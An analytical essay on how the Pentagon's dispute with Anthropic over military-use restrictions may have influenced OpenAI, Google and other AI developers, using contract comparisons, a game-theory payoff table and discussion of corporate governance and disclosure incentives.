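OpenAI argues that its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's original contract did. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, where it can check how the Pentagon uses them, and does not install them on weapons or other devices. Engineers with security clearances help oversee the work. OpenAI also says that its contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the limits would remain if the government later relaxed them.

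Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* disputes that the contract rules out surveillance in the way OpenAI claimed. The weapons clause also has a gap because it forbids independent control only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI's technical control therefore offers more protection than the contract's wording, at least while the company is willing to use it. Google has less technical control and weaker contract wording. It has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and its contract's phrase "should not be used for" expresses an expectation more than a prohibition.

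In May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Several mainly sell chips or computing capacity and had no well-known limits on military use to give up.

The best direct evidence that the dispute influenced a competitor comes from OpenAI. It had stayed out of classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. It said it signed because the military needed good AI and because it wanted to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and American developers. But OpenAI was already negotiating, so it might have signed without the dispute. The day before the designation, Altman told employees that OpenAI would seek the same two limits as Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Pentagon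 brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

OpenAI's terms then became stricter. Three days after the designation, the company announced new wording that barred the Pentagon from tracking Americans with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had felt pressure from users leaving for Claude. The punishment of Anthropic may have hurried OpenAI into a deal, but the public reaction to it also helped improve the terms.

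Google's agreement fits the retaliation argument better, because it came two months after the designation and was reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Google may have decided that insisting on firm limits was dangerous. But it also had less bargaining power by then. In mid-February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a Pentagon official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace because other developers were "just behind" in specialised government work. By late April the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI. Drafts of the contract could help show which explanation is right. Fear would be the likelier reason if Google had asked for binding limits before 27 February and withdrew the request in the following days, while competition would be likelier if it gave way only as other suppliers signed.

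The Future of Life Institute's ratings roughly measure adaptation across the three developers that raised the most money. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Anthropic's rating fell by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and xAI's by 0.52. Weighted by the money each has raised since March, these changes lowered the average rating by about 0.13, while the movement of money raised it by 0.02. But xAI accounts for nearly all of the fall, and the ratings hardly cover military use, so they can't show whether the Pentagon's demands had any effect.

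### Whether the government has created a prisoner's dilemma

Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* that the US government has put AI developers in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do. The developers' safeguards might survive if they all kept them. But none can be sure that the others will, and any company that holds out alone loses government work to a competitor. Gregory thinks this differs from an ordinary race to the bottom because the government maintains the incentives that cause it.

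Suppose two developers compete for military work worth 10 units of profit. Each also values its usage restrictions at 3, because they help it recruit staff or because its leaders believe in them. If both make the same choice, they split the work. If only one drops its restrictions, it gets all the work. One developer's payoffs are then:

| | Its rival keeps restrictions | Its rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
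| It keeps restrictions | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| It drops them | 10 | 5 |

Each developer does better in both columns by dropping the restrictions, so both drop them and get 5, although both would have got 8 by keeping them. The government has not punished anyone in this example. A large buyer can create the dilemma just by preferring suppliers without restrictions, so the dilemma would remain even if a court stopped all retaliation.

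A penalty can change a developer's decision if the developer would otherwise have refused alone. Suppose customers admire the one company that refuses, and their support is worth another 3. Refusing alone is then worth 6, more than the 5 from joining its rival. If the government imposes a penalty of 2, refusing is worth only 4, and the developer gives in because of the retaliation.

The example also shows why a public stand may be profitable for one company without spreading to others. Without the penalty, a developer should keep its restrictions if its rival has dropped them, but should still drop them if its rival has kept them, because 10 is more than 8. One company will therefore probably refuse while the other signs, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Anthropic's sales kept growing, and The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026) cites reports that removals of the ChatGPT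 app rose by 295% in the days after OpenAI's announcement. A third developer that refused might win much less support, since customers who care about these limits can already choose Anthropic.

Gregory's argument depends on how much a defence contract offers. He writes that a single contract can be worth billions of dollars and bring access to data that no private company could otherwise have. But the Pentagon agreement was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, so losing it alone gave the company little reason to drop its restrictions. Hegseth's threat to stop every military contractor from dealing with the company was a much stronger reason. For large developers, such a threat probably matters more than the contract itself. A start-up that would get half its income from a Pentagon contract might drop its restrictions without any threat.

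Karnofsky, writing about pauses in development, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. They would rather race than have everyone stop, so they have no interest in the cooperation that could solve a prisoner's dilemma. Usage restrictions look more like a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI said it wanted limits similar to Anthropic's and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, which would have reduced what any of them could gain by accepting worse terms.

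### Who should set limits on military use

Many people in government would reject the argument so far, which treats the loss of a company's usage restrictions as a loss of caution. Elected officials answer to voters for how the armed forces behave, while a software company's chief executive does not. If each supplier could decide which lawful operations to support, a commander might face different rules for every product, and a few unelected executives would have a say in national defence. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that access for all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). He added that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal.

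Anthropic's restrictions still had support from people who take military needs seriously. OPB quoted a commentator who had been less sympathetic to Google in its 2018 dispute with the Pentagon but called Anthropic's restrictions "reasonable" because language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier may know better than its customer when a product is too unreliable for a particular use, which is a good reason to warn the government and refuse to sell the product for that use. That knowledge gives the supplier less authority over surveillance, where the main disagreement is about what the law should allow.

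The democratic argument would be stronger if Congress had set the limits. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing rules on military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" that would give people at least a few seconds to think before an AI weapon acts, so that their approval would be more than a formality. Without such laws, "all lawful uses" leaves many decisions to the department that wants to use the technology. The Next Web argues that the government was willing to have the protections but did not want to be bound to them by contract.

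If Congress wrote both limits into law, developers could drop their own versions without making the industry less cautious, and the government would have no refusal to punish. Until then, replacing a firm contractual ban with a promise to follow the law removes a safeguard. Someone can believe that officials should make the final decisions about lawful military operations and still object to the measures against Anthropic, because the Pentagon could have bought from another company.

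### Silence, and promises that nobody makes

Companies can also respond in ways that comparing published policies would not reveal, such as saying less about what their models can do. The June export controls followed reports that Amazon had told the White House about a weakness in one of Anthropic's models. Other developers could conclude that evidence of danger invites government action, and so publish less of it or avoid collecting it. Karnofsky's account of the old scaling policy describes a similar temptation, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. In that case the feared penalty was a pause the company would have imposed on itself, and a hostile government would add a second penalty.

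Researchers could look for this by having independent testers measure the same abilities that developers report on. If the testers' results were close to the companies' before June 2026 and well above them afterwards, the companies had probably become less thorough or less candid. A cluster of results just below a reporting threshold would be another sign. If a company must report any model that scores 50 on a test of biological knowledge, and its next five models score between 46 and 49 while independent testers put them between 45 and 60, it may be choosing its tests to stay under the limit. Protection for whistleblowers would help employees reveal findings that managers had suppressed, but independent testing is more useful here because employees would have nothing to reveal if managers had never ordered the test.

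Anthropic's current policy requires the company to disclose in general terms when it removes material from a public risk report, and any outside reviewers it uses must comment on whether the removals were justified. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

A company can also avoid punishment by deciding privately, case by case, what to refuse, rather than making a public promise that might provoke it. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the public learned of this only in late April. Google was almost certainly not reacting to the designation, which came on February 27. But its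 withdrawal shows that a company can turn down military work without provoking a public fight, and that a count of published restrictions would miss this kind of caution. Private restraint is also easier to abandon, because competitors and customers can't hold a company to a rule they have never seen.

Developers leave no record of the promises they decide not to make, so researchers would have to estimate how many they would otherwise have made. They could compare restrictions on governments with restrictions on only private customers in new developers' published policies. Suppose that before March 2026, 40% of new developers restricted military use and 80% banned their models from writing fraudulent emails. If a year later the first figure had fallen to 20% and the second was still 80%, fear of the government would be a likely explanation. If both had halved, developers would probably have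 become less interested in restrictions generally. The comparison would be more convincing if the change appeared mainly among American companies that hoped to sell to federal agencies.

In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion of Anthropic despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. A developer that can't tell which officials will prevail has a reason to avoid any promise that might annoy one of them, so companies could end up avoiding even promises the government would never punish.

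### Whether shareholders can force a retreat

Now that Anthropic's shares trade on a stock exchange, investors who think its restrictions are too expensive might try to make the company drop them. Even if they bought every share on the open market, they could not force the change by voting or replace the directors, because the founders control general shareholder votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

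Shareholders would also struggle to win in court by arguing that the restrictions cost them money, because the directors of a public benefit corporation have to consider more than profit. Courts generally accept a decision made by informed directors with no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made it. A board could therefore turn down a large contract for the sake of the mission with little legal risk.

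The same freedom protects a board that accepts the contract. Delaware law specifies which interests directors must consider, but it doesn't require them to keep any particular promise. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and mission, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a looser safety policy can't sue on that basis.

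The trust has more influence than the public, but it can't veto changes to the scaling policy, which the board approves "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees could replace directors who ignored them, but probably too late to stop a particular decision. The two restrictions the Pentagon objected to have even less formal protection, because they belong to Anthropic's usage policy, which these rules don't cover.

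The February revision supports critics who say that nothing in this structure binds Anthropic to its safety commitments. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation with a trust, and no stock market investor could have pressed it to change, yet it withdrew its best-known promise. Williams and Freund suggest firmer commitments that the company could easily have made, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain capability. The structure does protect the founders' freedom to decide, which they used to keep two restrictions in the Pentagon dispute. Their successors could drop those restrictions.

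Investors can still exert pressure by selling. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money, but for Anthropic this effect is modest. To raise $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company would have to issue new shares equal to about 3.3% of its existing shares. If political trouble lowered the valuation by 10%, that would rise to about 3.7%. The fall would probably affect the founders and employees more, because many employees own shares. If market pressure does lead Anthropic to retreat from its safety commitments, it is more likely to do so by influencing the people who run the company than through a shareholder vote.

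Listing also exposes a company to lawsuits from shareholders, who may say it misled them if it publicly guarantees to pause under certain conditions and then doesn't. That risk could make executives keep their promises, but it could also lead their lawyers to replace firm promises with goals. Anthropic had already made that change in February, when it described its new safety targets as public goals "rather than being hard commitments".
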